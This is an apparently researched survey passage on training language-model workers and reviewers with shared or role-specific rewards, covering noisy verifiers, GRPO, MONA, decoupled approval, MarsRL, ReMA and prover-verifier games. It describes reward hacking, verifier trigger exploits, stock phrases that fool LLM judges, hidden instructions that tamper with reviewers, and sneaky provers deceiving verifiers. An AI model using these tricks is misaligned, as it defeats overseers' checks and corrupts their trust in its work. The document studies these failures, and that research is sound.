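A developer who knows a and b can correct the reward by subtracting a from the verdict and dividing by 1 − a − b, as Cai and colleagues do. With the careful reviewer, an accepted patch then scores about 1.14 and a rejected one about −0.29. These scores average exactly 1 for correct patches and 0 for faulty ones. Ordinary GRPO cancels out this correction for the same reason that it can cancel out the size of a fine, so Cai and colleagues omit the division by the group's standard deviation. Their second correction needs only b, which they estimate by having a small language model recheck a sample of rejected answers. Used with a rule-based checker for maths answers, it raised four models' average accuracy on six benchmarks by 1.4 to 2.4 percentage points over uncorrected training.

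In some runs of the same experiments, the small language model's verdict was the whole reward. All four models did worse on average than with the rule-based checker. One, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, fell from 12.6% before training to 8.7% after it.

### Errors that follow a pattern

Real reviewers tend to make the same mistake every time they meet the same kind of work, and a worker can learn to produce that kind. Suppose the careful reviewer always accepts a faulty patch if it comes with a long and confident test report, but accepts a correct patch only 90% of the time. For this kind of faulty work, 1 − a − b is −0.1, so training favours it over correct work. While such patches are rare, the overall false acceptance rate stays near 0.2 and the index near 0.7, so the reviewer still looks safe. The index has to be positive for every kind of faulty work the worker might produce,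 and an average over past work can't establish that.

A much less reliable trick can also earn more reward than honest work, because a worker can choose to make an honest attempt but can't guarantee that it will succeed. On the hard bug from the earlier example, where q is 0.2, an honest attempt is accepted 34% of the time, so a trick that works half the time earns more on average. On the easier bug, an honest attempt is accepted 76% of the time, so the same trick earns less. Tricks of roughly this strength exist. Cai and colleagues cite tests in which language models acting as judges accepted between 35% and 66.8% of wrong answers that began with a stock phrase about solving the problem step by step.

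*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reports experiments with such patterns deliberately built into a verifier. One rule made the verifier accept wrong answers containing the trigger "python". When the rule applied every time, training collapsed. When it applied 80% of the time, training was much slower but didn't collapse completely. At 50%, the model did not exploit the rule and learned almost as well as with a perfect verifier. If the verifier made no other errors, the index for the triggered answers was 0, 0.2 and 0.5 respectively, and training went better as the index rose.

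In an experiment by Cai and colleagues, a positive index did not prevent harm when the verifier's errors depended on an answer's format. The verifier accepted 20% of wrong answers, and it rejected 5% of correct answers in some formats and 45% in others. The index was therefore at least 0.35 for every format, yet uncorrected training lowered a small Qwen model's average accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%. Training with either correction raised it above 31%, even though the errors violated the assumptions behind both corrections. The experiment covered only one model and one pattern of errors, but it shows that systematic errors can change the outcome of training as well as slow it.

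Persistent errors can also be nearly harmless. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Chuyifei Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 short Python tasks and preregistered the analysis. One set of runs used the original tests, about three per task, which pass the same wrong programs every time. The other used about a hundred extra tests per task. After 400 steps, the model trained on the stricter tests was ahead by only 0.20 percentage points on held-out tasks, and the data ruled out a gap of more than about 0.75 points. In two other model families, the gap also stayed within the preregistered limit of 1.5 points. About half of the rewarded programs that failed the stricter tests were actually wrong. But the model didn't produce more of them as training went on, and untrained models already wrote the same faulty programs.

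These results may differ because some mistakes can be exploited more widely than others. A trigger word works on every task, so each success teaches the model something it can use on the next one, whereas a gap in one task's tests rewards one wrong program on that task only. Zhang's models were also small and trained briefly, so a stronger model might still learn to look for gaps.

Chuyifei Zhang also notes that other researchers obtained large gains on a maths benchmark from random rewards and traced the gains to the way GRPO limits the size of its updates. A random reward has an index of zero, for which the model of Rad and colleagues predicts no systematic change. A rising score is therefore poor evidence that the verdicts carried any information.

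### When the reviewer rejects every attempt

GRPO compares attempts with each other, so it learns nothing from a group in which they all receive the same verdict. *DRIFT* (2026) calls such a group degenerate. If the reviewer accepts each attempt with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all n attempts in a group get the same verdict is

pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ.

At an acceptance rate of 5%, the reviewer rejects all eight attempts in about 66% of groups. The table shows how often a group provides no learning signal at the three group sizes mentioned earlier.

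| Acceptance rate | Groups of 8 | Groups of 16 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 5% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 20% | 17% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 95% | 66% | 44% | 4% |

The groups lost at 95% are those where the reviewer accepts everything. Losing them is harmless if the worker has mastered the task, but it is a serious problem if the reviewer has stopped checking.

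A low acceptance rate can come from a hard task or a strict reviewer. Suppose half of a worker's patches are correct, and the reviewer rejects every faulty patch and 90% of the correct ones, so it accepts 5% overall. An audit of accepted patches would find nothing wrong, yet the worker learns nothing from two thirds of the groups. A reviewer that withholds acceptance can therefore stall the worker's learning without any change in the worker's ability.

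One acceptance in a group of eight attempts gives about two thirds of the largest possible training signal. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that the size of the update from a group is proportional to the standard deviation of its verdicts, which is 0.33 when the reviewer accepts one of the eight attempts and peaks at 0.5 when it accepts four. A strong signal helps if the accepted attempt is correct, but on a task that the worker never gets right, every acceptance is an error. If the reviewer accepts 5% of wrong attempts, about a third of the groups contain at least one false acceptance. The worker learns only from these groups, so all it can learn from the task is what gets past the reviewer. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out that rare acceptances also get a disproportionate weight, because the weight on an accepted attempt is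 the square root of the ratio of rejections to acceptances.

One proposed way to learn from groups that fail completely is to make the task easier. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) reports that ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% of a set of hard problems within 16 tries each, and that giving the model the start of a worked solution made many of the others learnable. This method needs a worked solution, and it doesn't help if the reviewer rejects correct work.

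Another is to stop comparing attempts with the group's average. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) gives every accepted attempt an advantage of +1 and every rejected one −1, so a group of eight rejections pushes the model away from all eight attempts. The paper proves that, for small updates, this raises the chance that a later group contains a success. But with the strict reviewer above, about 47% of the rejected patches are correct, so each such group would push the worker away from nearly four correct patches on average. Rejected patches are slightly more likely to be faulty than the worker's patches overall, so the average push is still in the right direction, but it is weak and noisy.

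When every attempt in a group is rejected, even a small penalty on effort becomes the whole training signal and teaches the worker to write less. Suppose the developer subtracts 0.01 from the reward of any long attempt, and four of the eight rejected attempts are long. The rewards are then −0.01 and 0, and subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns them into advantages of −1 and +1. The same penalty would be too small to matter if some of the attempts had succeeded.

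### How two learners can settle on stalling

So far the reviewer's error rates have been fixed, but if the reviewer is also learning, each agent can lead the other to give up. Suppose the reviewer can't tell good work from bad and must decide how often to accept. Effort always produces good work but subtracts 1 from the worker's reward, while shirking always produces bad work. Both agents receive 3 when good work is accepted, −3 when bad work is accepted, and 0 when work is rejected.

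| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Worker makes the effort | worker 2, reviewer 3 | worker −1, reviewer 0 |
| Worker shirks | worker −3, reviewer −3 | worker 0, reviewer 0 |

If the reviewer accepts with probability A, the worker earns 3A − 1 on average from effort and −3A from shirking, so effort is better when A is above 1/6. If the worker makes an effort with probability e, the reviewer earns 3e − 3(1 − e) on average from accepting, which is positive when e is above 1/2. Unlike the inspection game, this game has two stable outcomes in which each agent sticks to one action. Both agents prefer the one where the worker makes an effort and the reviewer accepts. In the other, the worker shirks and the reviewer rejects. Neither agent can improve on that outcome by changing its action alone, because a worker that starts to make an effort earns −1 instead of 0, and a reviewer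 that starts to accept gets bad work.

The outcome depends on where the agents start. If each one adjusts its probability in proportion to what it would gain, and both learn at the same speed, they end up working when e + A starts above 2/3 and stalled when it starts below. Suppose both probabilities start at 30%. Acceptance is common enough to reward effort, so the worker's effort at first rises to about 35%. But the reviewer still sees mostly bad work, so it accepts less and less often. Once its acceptance rate drops below 1/6, the worker no longer gains from effort, and both probabilities fall to zero.

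Game theorists call this a coordination problem, and researchers have studied it in learners that each treat the other as part of the environment. Kapoor (2018), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, observes that most successes of reinforcement learning have involved a single agent in a largely stable environment. Two independent learners lose that stability because each one's best action keeps changing as the other learns. Claus and Boutilier showed in 1998 that pairs of independent learners can miss the best joint action even when they share every reward, and that they miss it more often when the penalty for failing to coordinate is larger. A larger penalty also makes coordination harder here. If the penalty to both agents for accepted bad work rises from 3 to 9, the starting total they need rises from 2/3 to 5/6, because the reviewer becomes more cautious. A developer who raises the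 penalty for false acceptance may get a safer reviewer or a system that delivers nothing.

A reviewer that can partly judge the work makes stalling less likely. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, following its judgment beats rejecting everything once the worker makes an effort on more than 18% of patches, compared with the 50% needed before a blind reviewer should accept. The stalled outcome remains possible because, against a worker that always shirks, this reviewer would lose 0.6 per patch on average by following its judgment and nothing by rejecting everything.

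The outcome also depends on how heavily effort is penalized. If there is no penalty, any chance of acceptance makes effort worthwhile, and the agents can remain stalled only if the reviewer never accepts. In training, the penalty would usually be on length or computing time, and a developer can remove it or apply it only to accepted work. Some training experiments have measured agents that contribute little to a team, but the trap in this game is only one possible reason for that. More generally, in *Social Sanction Gaming gives Multi-Agent AIs Powerful Control over their Reinforcement*, Khoriaty and Riché (2026) argue speculatively that an agent whose choices decide whether others receive a reward also influences what they learn.

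### Decoupled approval

A worker may be able to interfere with the verdict, for example by hiding an instruction in a patch that makes the reviewer approve it. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato et al., 2020) proposes a way to train an agent so that it gains nothing from such tampering. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy. Before either is carried out, an overseer says how far it approves of one of them, called the query. The agent then carries out the other action, and the algorithm learns only from the feedback on the query.

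Suppose an honest overseer would score a normal patch at 0.8 and an attempt to tamper at 0, but successful tampering turns any score into 1. In ordinary training, the agent tampers before it is scored, so tampering earns 1 and beats a normal patch. With decoupled approval, the overseer scores the proposal to tamper while the feedback is still honest, and gives it 0. The action to be scored is also drawn separately from the action carried out, which gives some protection even if tampering does reach the feedback. If the agent carries out tampering 10% of the time, the average score is 0.1 for a proposal to tamper and 0.82 for a normal patch, because the corruption raises both. The gap shrinks from 0.8 to 0.72, but the normal patch still scores higher.

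This argument requires the two draws to be independent and the overseer to be able to judge an action from its description, without seeing what it does. The feedback must also arrive before the action, or else tampering must not favour some queries over others. An agent that permanently changed the overseer to approve only of tampering would break that last condition, and later feedback would then reinforce the tampering. Finally, the overseer's honest approval has to be worth following, since the agent learns to maximize it.

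Code review already satisfies part of this, because the verdict normally comes before the patch enters the main copy of the program. But a reviewer that runs the patch to test it has carried out the action before giving its verdict, so any tampering in the code can already have taken effect. The bigger limitation for a worker and reviewer is that a misleading patch misleads the reviewer just as well when it is only a query. Decoupled approval removes the incentive to corrupt the reviewer's feedback but leaves the incentive to exploit its honest mistakes, because the verdict still sets the reward, with the same a and b.

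### Approval of each step in place of the later outcome

MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), a training method that Farquhar and colleagues introduced in 2025, deliberately makes reward depend on approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a later success reinforces the earlier steps that led to it, so an agent can learn a series of harmless-looking steps that leads to a high score it doesn't deserve. MONA rewards each step only for its immediate result and for how useful an overseer judges it likely to be. The overseer may consider long-term effects, but what actually happens later doesn't change the step's reward.

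Suppose a coding agent writes the tests for a patch and then the patch itself. If the reward for passing the tests is also credited to the test-writing step, the agent has a reason to write weak tests. Under MONA, the reward for the tests is the overseer's opinion of them and doesn't depend on whether the patch later passes. The overseer doesn't have to recognize a plan to exploit weak tests, as long as it doesn't prefer weak tests to good ones. Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in two-step tasks with language models and longer tasks in a simple grid world, and found that it prevented multi-step reward hacking that ordinary training produced.

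The same change could help a reviewer that shares a reward for the final result. In the case that Liu and colleagues described, a corrector's later success reinforced a false rejection. That couldn't happen if the reward for each verdict came only from an overseer's judgment of that verdict.

Decoupled approval separates the action that the overseer judges from the action that the agent carries out, while MONA separates the reward for a step from what follows it. MONA limits the agent to learning what the overseer can recognize as useful in advance. If a coding agent reorganizes a program in a way that helps ten steps later, but the overseer sees no point in it, training discourages the change however well it turns out. An overly cautious overseer can also stall the agent by approving nothing, and no later success can correct this problem. Within a single step, the agent can still learn a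 trick that fools the overseer, and whether training favours that trick depends on how often it wins approval compared with honest work.

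## Training experiments with teams that solve, check and correct

A shared reward is the simplest way to train several agents as a team, because it doesn't require judging each agent's work separately. Most experiments on its effects use maths exercises, where the team's answer can be checked against a known one. The score comes from that check or from tests, so no reviewer's verdict directly sets a worker's reward. These experiments can still show how a shared reward changes the behaviour of workers and reviewers, and what happens when each role has its own reward.

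### A verifier that earns reward for a mistake

MarsRL, the training method of Liu and colleagues, uses two workers, a solver and a corrector, and one reviewer, a verifier. The solver writes a solution and the verifier checks it. If the verifier reports no error, the process ends. Otherwise, the corrector revises the solution and the verifier checks the revision. Training allows at most two corrections per problem.

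If the verifier wrongly rejects a correct solution but the corrector still returns a right answer, the verifier receives the shared reward despite its mistake. When four of the eight attempts in a group end with the right answer, the false rejection gets an advantage of +1, the same as a correct verdict in another successful attempt.

MarsRL instead scores each role against the reference answer, so the same false rejection earns a negative reward. Because the verifier writes a group of reports on the same solution, training also compares a false rejection more directly with correct verdicts.

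These rewards don't depend on what later agents do, so Liu and colleagues can also train on each agent's output as soon as it is finished. Waiting for the whole sequence could take a long time, because a problem can pass through five agents, each writing up to 64,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

However, the reference covers only the final answer. If the solver reaches the right number through a faulty argument, a verifier that reports the fault gets a negative reward. The rule therefore trains the verifier to predict whether the answer is right, which is an imperfect substitute for checking the reasoning.

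### How much of the gain comes from the rewards

Liu and colleagues used one open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507, in all three roles. They report that accuracy on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for school students, rose from 86.5% for the untrained solver working alone to 93.3% for the trained team. On BeyondAIME, a second set of maths problems, it rose from 64.9% to 73.8%. The table separates the effect of working as a team from the effect of training, and adds two ablations, or runs that leave out part of the method.

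| Outputs used for training | AIME 2025: solver alone | AIME 2025: team | BeyondAIME: solver alone | BeyondAIME: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 85.6% | 64.9% | 63.3% |
| Solver's only | 89.5% | 90.8% | 67.3% | 66.0% |
| Verifier's and corrector's only | 90.4% | 91.7% | 69.0% | 71.1% |
| All three roles' | 91.1% | 93.3% | 70.2% | 73.8% |

Checking and correcting made the results slightly worse before training. After full training, the solver alone accounts for 4.6 points of the 6.8-point gain on AIME 2025, and checking and correcting add the other 2.2. On BeyondAIME, the solver accounts for 5.3 points, and checking and correcting add 3.6.

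The solver improved more when training used only the verifier's and corrector's outputs than when it used only the solver's own. This is possible because the same model plays every role. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model learned to reason longer. Its checking and correcting outputs grew from about 5,000 to 30,000 tokens, and its solutions grew from 19,000 to 28,000 even though the training data contained no solutions. When training used only solutions, their length reached about 23,000 tokens. Some of the improvement may therefore come from longer reasoning rather than better judgment of errors.

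Training all three roles raised the team's accuracy by 2.5 points on AIME 2025 and 7.8 on BeyondAIME compared with training on the solver's outputs alone. This is the gain from training the verifier and corrector at all, and it includes the effect of giving the verifier more incorrect solutions, which improved error detection with the reward rule unchanged. Liu and colleagues did not train the same team with a shared reward, so it is unknown how much of the gain a shared reward would have produced. Their example of the false rejection is a sound argument about incentives, but it does not measure how often such rejections occur or how training changes them.

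The trained verifier and corrector also helped a solver they had not trained with. DeepSeek V3.1 scored 88.3% on AIME 2025 when it played all three roles without this training. Replacing its verifier and corrector with the trained ones raised the score to 91.2%. The verifier had evidently learned more than the habits of the solver it trained with.

### An agent that stops contributing

A shared reward can also leave one agent doing almost all the work. Wan and colleagues introduced a training method called ReMA in 2025. In it, a meta-thinking agent plans, monitors progress and decides when to finish, while a reasoning agent carries out the steps. Both are the same model with different instructions, and every turn receives the team's final reward. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025), Zhang, Li and colleagues found that the reasoning agent often returned a blank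 response or copied what the meta-thinking agent had written.

In one case, the team had to count the arrangements of the letters in ELLIPSE. The meta-thinking agent noticed that L appears twice but missed the second E, so it calculated 7!/2! = 2,520. The reasoning agent returned a blank. The meta-thinking agent then ended the discussion, and the reasoning agent gave 2,520 as the answer. The correct answer is 7!/(2! × 2!) = 1,260. The reasoning agent could have caught the mistake by counting the letters itself.

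To measure each agent's influence, Zhang and colleagues prevented the model from attending to one agent's message and recorded how much this changed the probabilities of the next message. In the untrained team, both agents had substantial influence. Under ReMA, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly at first and then fell almost to zero, while the meta-thinking agent's grew.

Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, fell from 75.0% for the untrained team to 74.4% after training. That is a difference of three problems, too few to establish that training made the team worse. An instruction not to give trivial responses raised accuracy to 75.6%. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, also trained a team from Qwen2.5-7B with a shared-reward version of ReMA, and the team's MATH500 score rose from 74.4% to 75.4%.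 Across the seven benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues used, ReMA raised the 7-billion-parameter team's average from 50.2% to 52.0%. The shared reward usually improved the team, but a single agent trained with GRPO averaged 55.1%, and the single agent also scored higher than the team with 3-billion and 14-billion-parameter models.

Economic models of free-riding assume that effort reduces the worker's own payoff, but ReMA has no obvious penalty for effort. Zhang and colleagues blame a step in its training algorithm that divides each attempt's learning signal by its number of turns. If a two-turn attempt and a four-turn attempt both succeed with an advantage of +1, each turn has a weight of 1/2 in the first and 1/4 in the second, so training reinforces each turn of the shorter attempt twice as strongly. In the first 20 training steps, attempts with blank or copied messages had fewer turns,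 which fits this explanation.

The argument is incomplete because the same division applies to failures. Zhang and colleagues say that training penalizes a short failure less than a long one, but their formula implies the opposite. With an advantage of −1, the short failure gets a weight of −1/2 and the long one −1/4. If short and long attempts succeed equally often, the stronger push towards short successes and the stronger push away from short failures cancel on average. The division can speed up a move towards short attempts that already do better, but it doesn't by itself explain why they would do better.

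Their remedy removes the division and adds two small rewards to the shared one. The first depends on a message's influence on the next message, averaged over similar messages in other attempts. The second teaches the reasoning agent to discard its earlier work and start again when this makes a correct final answer more likely, or a wrong one less likely. The full method averages about 50.0% on the four benchmarks used for the ablations, against 41.0% for ReMA. The average falls to 45.0% when the division is restored, 43.6% without the influence reward, and 47.2% without the restart reward. The division therefore seems to matter, but removing it is only part of the remedy. Zhang and colleagues also trained the model on written examples of restarting before reinforcement learning began, so its rewards were not its only advantage over ReMA.

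A reward for influence can reinforce misleading messages, since they can change a teammate's next step as much as helpful ones. Zhang and colleagues limited this risk by giving the influence reward a weight of only 0.1 alongside the reward for the final answer.

They also tried having a separate model score every turn, but training collapsed after 30 steps. They attribute this to reward hacking, which is plausible. However, their formula adds the score to the ratio between the model's new and old probabilities, which GRPO uses to control its updates, so interference with those updates could also have caused the collapse. Training with ReMA's ordinary shared reward was also unstable. The 7-billion-parameter team's reward fell to zero after about 150 steps, and the 3-billion-parameter team collapsed after about 20. These teams had stalled in the sense used for worker–reviewer pairs, although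 no reviewer was withholding acceptance.

### Finding each agent's contribution to one score

Other researchers keep the team's score and try to work out what each agent contributed to it. *Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) changes only the comparison that turns the score into an advantage. Suppose a team attempts a question eight times. Seven attempts succeed without using a search agent, and the only attempt that uses it fails. Standard GRPO gives the search agent's output an advantage of about −2.65. Dr. MAS compares an agent's outputs only with others by the same agent. There is no other search to compare this one with, so its advantage is zero.

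A shared reward doesn't always make a reviewer useless. Feng and colleagues tested this on a maths team in which a verifier either accepts the solver's solution or asks for another round. With ordinary shared-reward training, the team's average accuracy was 56.8% to 58.1% across four set-ups, slightly above the 55.9% and 56.6% of single agents trained on the same two models. With Dr. MAS, the team averaged 59.0% to 62.3%.

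In a second team, a verifier decides whether there is enough evidence to answer a question, a search agent finds more if needed, and a third agent writes the answer. When the three agents were separate copies of Qwen2.5-7B, the team learned to stop searching altogether under standard GRPO. The team averaged 28.0%, compared with 43.8% under Dr. MAS and 42.1% for a single trained agent. The verifier was in effect declaring the evidence sufficient without any search, which is close to unsupported acceptance. Dr. MAS used the same shared reward and avoided this failure, so the reward alone was not enough to cause it. Feng and colleagues attribute the failure to unusually large updates.

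Dr. MAS's headline result is a 15.2% relative improvement in average search accuracy across four set-ups, but the improvement is under 5% without the set-up in which searching stopped. The paper acknowledges that the method doesn't solve the problem of assigning credit across agents and turns.

Li and colleagues' method, counterfactual credit policy optimization (CCPO), compares the team's result with what would have happened without an agent. In their experiments, a thinker writes some initial reasoning and a solver gives the answer. The solver also answers the problem alone, and the thinker's credit is the team's score minus this solo score. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the thinker earns 1 when it turns a wrong answer into a right one, −1 when it does the reverse, and 0 when it makes no difference. The solver's credit combines the team and solo scores, because without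 a solver there would be no answer to compare.

CCPO beat shared reward in 13 of the 18 comparisons that Li and colleagues made using GRPO. On MATH500, it scored 1.0 to 2.2 points higher with all four base models. On AMC23, another set of competition problems, it raised one model's score from 25.0% to 35.0% but lowered another's from 57.5% to 45.0%. Each result comes from a single run, and CCPO used extra computation, so the smaller differences are weak evidence. When Li and colleagues removed the thinker from three CCPO-trained teams, MATH500 accuracy fell by 1.4 to 4.6 points, so the solvers were using the thinker's messages. We cannot tell whether CCPO was responsible, because there was no such test on teams trained with a shared reward.

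Li and colleagues prove that subtracting the solo score leaves the average direction of learning unchanged, provided that the solo attempt doesn't depend on what the thinker wrote. The subtraction can make learning less noisy, but it doesn't change which behaviour the reward favours. Applied to the verifier in MarsRL, the method would subtract the score of the solver's first answer. A false rejection followed by a successful correction would then earn 0 instead of 1, but correctly accepting the same answer would also earn 0, so the reward still wouldn't favour the correct verdict.

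Li and colleagues also tested a method in which the agents rate themselves and each other. The ratings adjust a reward of +1 or −1 for the final answer, so they can shift credit between the agents but cannot make the reward for a wrong answer positive. A highly rated agent gets more of the credit for a success and more of the blame for a failure. In a team that usually succeeds, each agent therefore has an incentive to overrate itself. The method did better than shared reward on some benchmarks and worse on others.

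COSAC (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026), designed for agents that act in a fixed order, estimates each agent's contribution by fitting a model that predicts the team's reward from the agents' choices. An agent's credit is the predicted reward for what it did minus the average predicted reward for what it might have done, including the effect on later agents. This takes extra computation but doesn't require anyone to score more answers.

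Deshmukh and colleagues used science questions to test how the value of separate credit depends on the team's goal. Four small models answered in turn, each seeing the earlier answers and reasoning. The team's reward was a mixture of individual correctness and correct consensus. They measured performance as the average reward over training, so teams that learned faster scored higher.

| Team's reward | Same credit for every agent | COSAC |
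|---|---|---|
| Correct consensus only | 0.663 | 0.721 |
| Equal mixture | 0.689 | 0.747 |
| Individual correctness only | 0.738 | 0.757 |

COSAC's lead was about three times as large when the reward included consensus as when it depended only on individual correctness. After training, the ordinary method scored slightly higher on individual correctness (0.922 against 0.903), though the error ranges overlap. The experiment used only ten questions, which the researchers chose because the agents initially disagreed and had room to improve. It also rewarded agreement only on the correct answer, so it did not test agents that are rewarded for agreeing on a wrong one.

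In a second test, closer to code review, a planner, an implementer, a reviewer and a finalizer worked on short Python tasks. The only reward was the share of unit tests that the final program passed. The average reward during training was 0.948 with COSAC and 0.867 when every agent received the same credit. However, a single task accounted for 81% of the difference, and the two methods reached the same final reward in 22 of 30 paired runs. The scores don't measure whether the reviewer's comments became more accurate.

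In simulated games, COSAC did slightly worse than shared credit with two agents, about equally well with four, and clearly better with ten. This suggests that separate credit may matter less for one worker and one reviewer than for a long pipeline. In a game where the reward depended on whether two agents' choices matched, using a statistical model that added up separate contributions led to slower learning than shared credit, while using one that modelled pairs of choices led to faster learning than both. Review resembles this game because accepting is good if the work is correct and bad if it isn't, so a reviewer's contribution cannot be estimated from its verdict alone.

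### Shared or role-specific reward

The four main methods differ in what they require and in how directly their authors compared them with a shared reward.

| Method | What determines an agent's learning signal | Extra requirement | Comparison with ordinary shared-reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MarsRL | Whether its own answer or verdict was correct | Ground truth for each solution | None |
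| Dr. MAS | The team's score, compared across that agent's own outputs | None of note | Higher average accuracy in all eight set-ups |
| CCPO | The thinker's effect on the score; a mixture of team and solo scores for the solver | Extra attempts without the thinker | Ahead in 13 of 18 comparisons with GRPO |
| COSAC | The estimated effect of its choice on the team's score | A way to sort outputs into types | Faster learning in both language-model tests |

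Dr. MAS, CCPO and COSAC are mainly designed to make learning from a team's score less noisy, while MarsRL replaces the team's score with a separate goal for each role. Better results from the first three therefore don't show that agents should have separate goals.

The case for a shared reward is strongest where there is no reference for judging each agent's contribution. The correct answer to a maths problem can be used to score a solver, a verifier and a corrector, and hidden unit tests could score a program before and after review. A plan or a helpful question has no comparable reference. If another model judges these contributions, the agents again have a reviewer they can learn to exploit.

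A shared reward also depends on what happens after the verdict. Suppose a corrector preserves 90% of correct solutions and repairs half of the wrong ones, and a verifier gives a solution an 80% chance of being correct. If the verifier accepts it, the final answer is right 80% of the time. If the verifier rejects it, the final answer is right 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82% of the time. A shared reward therefore favours rejection, whereas a reward for accurate verdicts favours acceptance because the solution is more likely to be correct than wrong.

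With these numbers, a shared reward favours rejecting any solution that is less than about 83% likely to be correct, whereas a reward for accuracy sets the threshold at 50%. A checker that appears to be withholding acceptance may therefore be making a sensible request for another attempt, at least if extra attempts carry no penalty.

Zhang's survey found no method, as of May 2026, that explicitly trains agents to decide when to stop. Feng and colleagues train this indirectly in their team of maths agents, because the verifier ends the work when it accepts an answer and the team's score rewards it for stopping at a good moment. The verifier in MarsRL also ends the work by accepting, but its reward depends only on whether the answer is right at that point.

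The experiments give mixed support to the objections to shared reward. The reasoning agent's loss of influence under ReMA is good evidence that something like free-riding can happen, but the training algorithm contributed to it. Feng and colleagues also got useful results from a shared reward in their solver–verifier teams. The experiments hardly test Zhang's warning that a related worker and reviewer may drift together, because the rewards are tied to ground truth through reference answers or unit tests.

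None of these experiments establishes that a shared reward teaches a verifier to reject more correct work. A direct test would train the same solver, verifier and corrector under each reward rule and compare false rejection rates as well as final accuracy. It would also vary how often the corrector makes correct solutions wrong, since that determines how much a false rejection harms the team.

The choice of rule matters more if the verdict also sets the worker's reward. A verifier that rejects solutions that are 80% likely to be correct may improve the team's answers, but four out of five of those rejections are wrong. In MarsRL, they would not lower the solver's reward, which comes from the reference answer. If the solver's reward depended on acceptance, they would penalize the solver for correct work and reduce 1 − a − b, the factor that determines how much the solver gains from improving.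 A shared reward for the reviewer is therefore safer when the verdict does not set the worker's reward.

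## Training experiments with a generator and a verifier that learn together

In the team experiments above, a worker gained nothing by persuading the reviewer. Other researchers make the worker's reward depend on the reviewer's judgment and train both agents, hoping to get work that is correct and easy to check. These experiments come closer to rewarding an agent for acceptance, though nearly all keep ground truth somewhere in the system.

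### Prover-verifier games

The idea comes from interactive proofs, which computer scientists have studied since the 1980s. A powerful but untrusted prover (the worker) tries to convince a weaker but trusted verifier (the reviewer) that a claim is true. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) gives the two standard requirements. Completeness means that the verifier accepts a true claim from an honest prover, except with some small probability. Soundness means that it rejects a false claim from any prover, again with a small probability of error. The two error probabilities must add up to less than 1. This is the earlier condition that a + b be less than 1, but here a must stay low even against the most deceptive prover possible, not just on average over ordinary mistakes.

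Anil and colleagues turned this into a game between neural networks in 2021. In their yes-or-no tasks, the prover sends one message before the verifier answers. The verifier's reward depends on giving the true answer, while the prover's depends only on the verifier saying yes, whether or not that is correct.

The prover always argues for yes, so its message is useful only if the verifier learns to demand something that the prover can't supply when the true answer is no. Anil and colleagues proved that whether the game produces such a verifier depends on how it is set up, including who moves first. If the verifier commits to a rule first, it has to choose one that will withstand the prover's best attempt to exploit it. Their experiments used small models and simple problems. Hammond and Adam-Day add that the stable outcomes of the one-message game match valid proofs only under restrictions,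 such as requiring that the prover never randomize. Without these restrictions, either can exist without the other.

### Training in rounds with a helpful and a sneaky prover

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied the game to language models and school maths problems. The prover wrote a worked solution and the verifier scored how likely it was to be correct. Both models came from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, but the verifier in the main run was pretrained with about a thousandth of the prover's compute. The verifier stood in for a human who has to check the work of a more capable system.

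At the start of each round, the researchers collect solutions from the original prover and from the provers of earlier rounds. Half of these solutions are correct, and the researchers train the verifier to score them above the incorrect ones. They then freeze the verifier and train the prover against it by reinforcement learning, randomly instructing the prover to be either helpful or sneaky. In both roles it should convince the verifier, with correct solutions when helpful and incorrect ones when sneaky. The new solutions are added to the verifier's training data for the next round, so the next verifier learns to give low scores to incorrect solutions that fooled the previous one. Both models start each round from their original weights.

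The prover's reward depends on both the verifier's verdict and the ground truth. The most successful version first shifts the verifier's scores for a batch of solutions so that they average zero, then assigns the rewards below.

| Solution | Helpful prover's reward | Sneaky prover's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 2 points above the average score | +2 | −2 |
| Incorrect, 2 points above the average score | −2 | +2 |
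| Correct or incorrect, below the average score | −1 | −1 |

The verifier learns only from ground truth, so it gains nothing by withholding acceptance or by granting it too freely.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) shows how the sneaky prover's mistakes changed during training. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. The sneaky solution from round 1 sets up the problem correctly but claims that 5 × 9 is 36. The round 3 solution has no arithmetic errors, so a reader who checks only the arithmetic would miss that it multiplies Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, which leads it to conclude that the father is 75.

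### Effects on the verifier and on human checkers

To test the verifiers, Kirchner and colleagues trained new provers only to fool them. These attacks took longer to succeed against verifiers from later rounds. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps against verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's compute. Verifiers with a thousandth of the compute remained open to two of the three kinds of attack until the last round. These results are evidence that deception became harder, but they are weaker than the soundness that the theory requires, and Kirchner and colleagues don't claim that the verifiers would withstand every prover.

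Training worked badly when the verifier was much smaller than the prover or the same size. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute rewarded padded, repetitive text, and the prover became weak and hard to follow. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust from round to round, possibly because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes more easily. Kirchner and colleagues couldn't rule out badly chosen training settings as the cause in either case. Still, the second result gives developers a reason to be cautious about using copies of one model as worker and reviewer.

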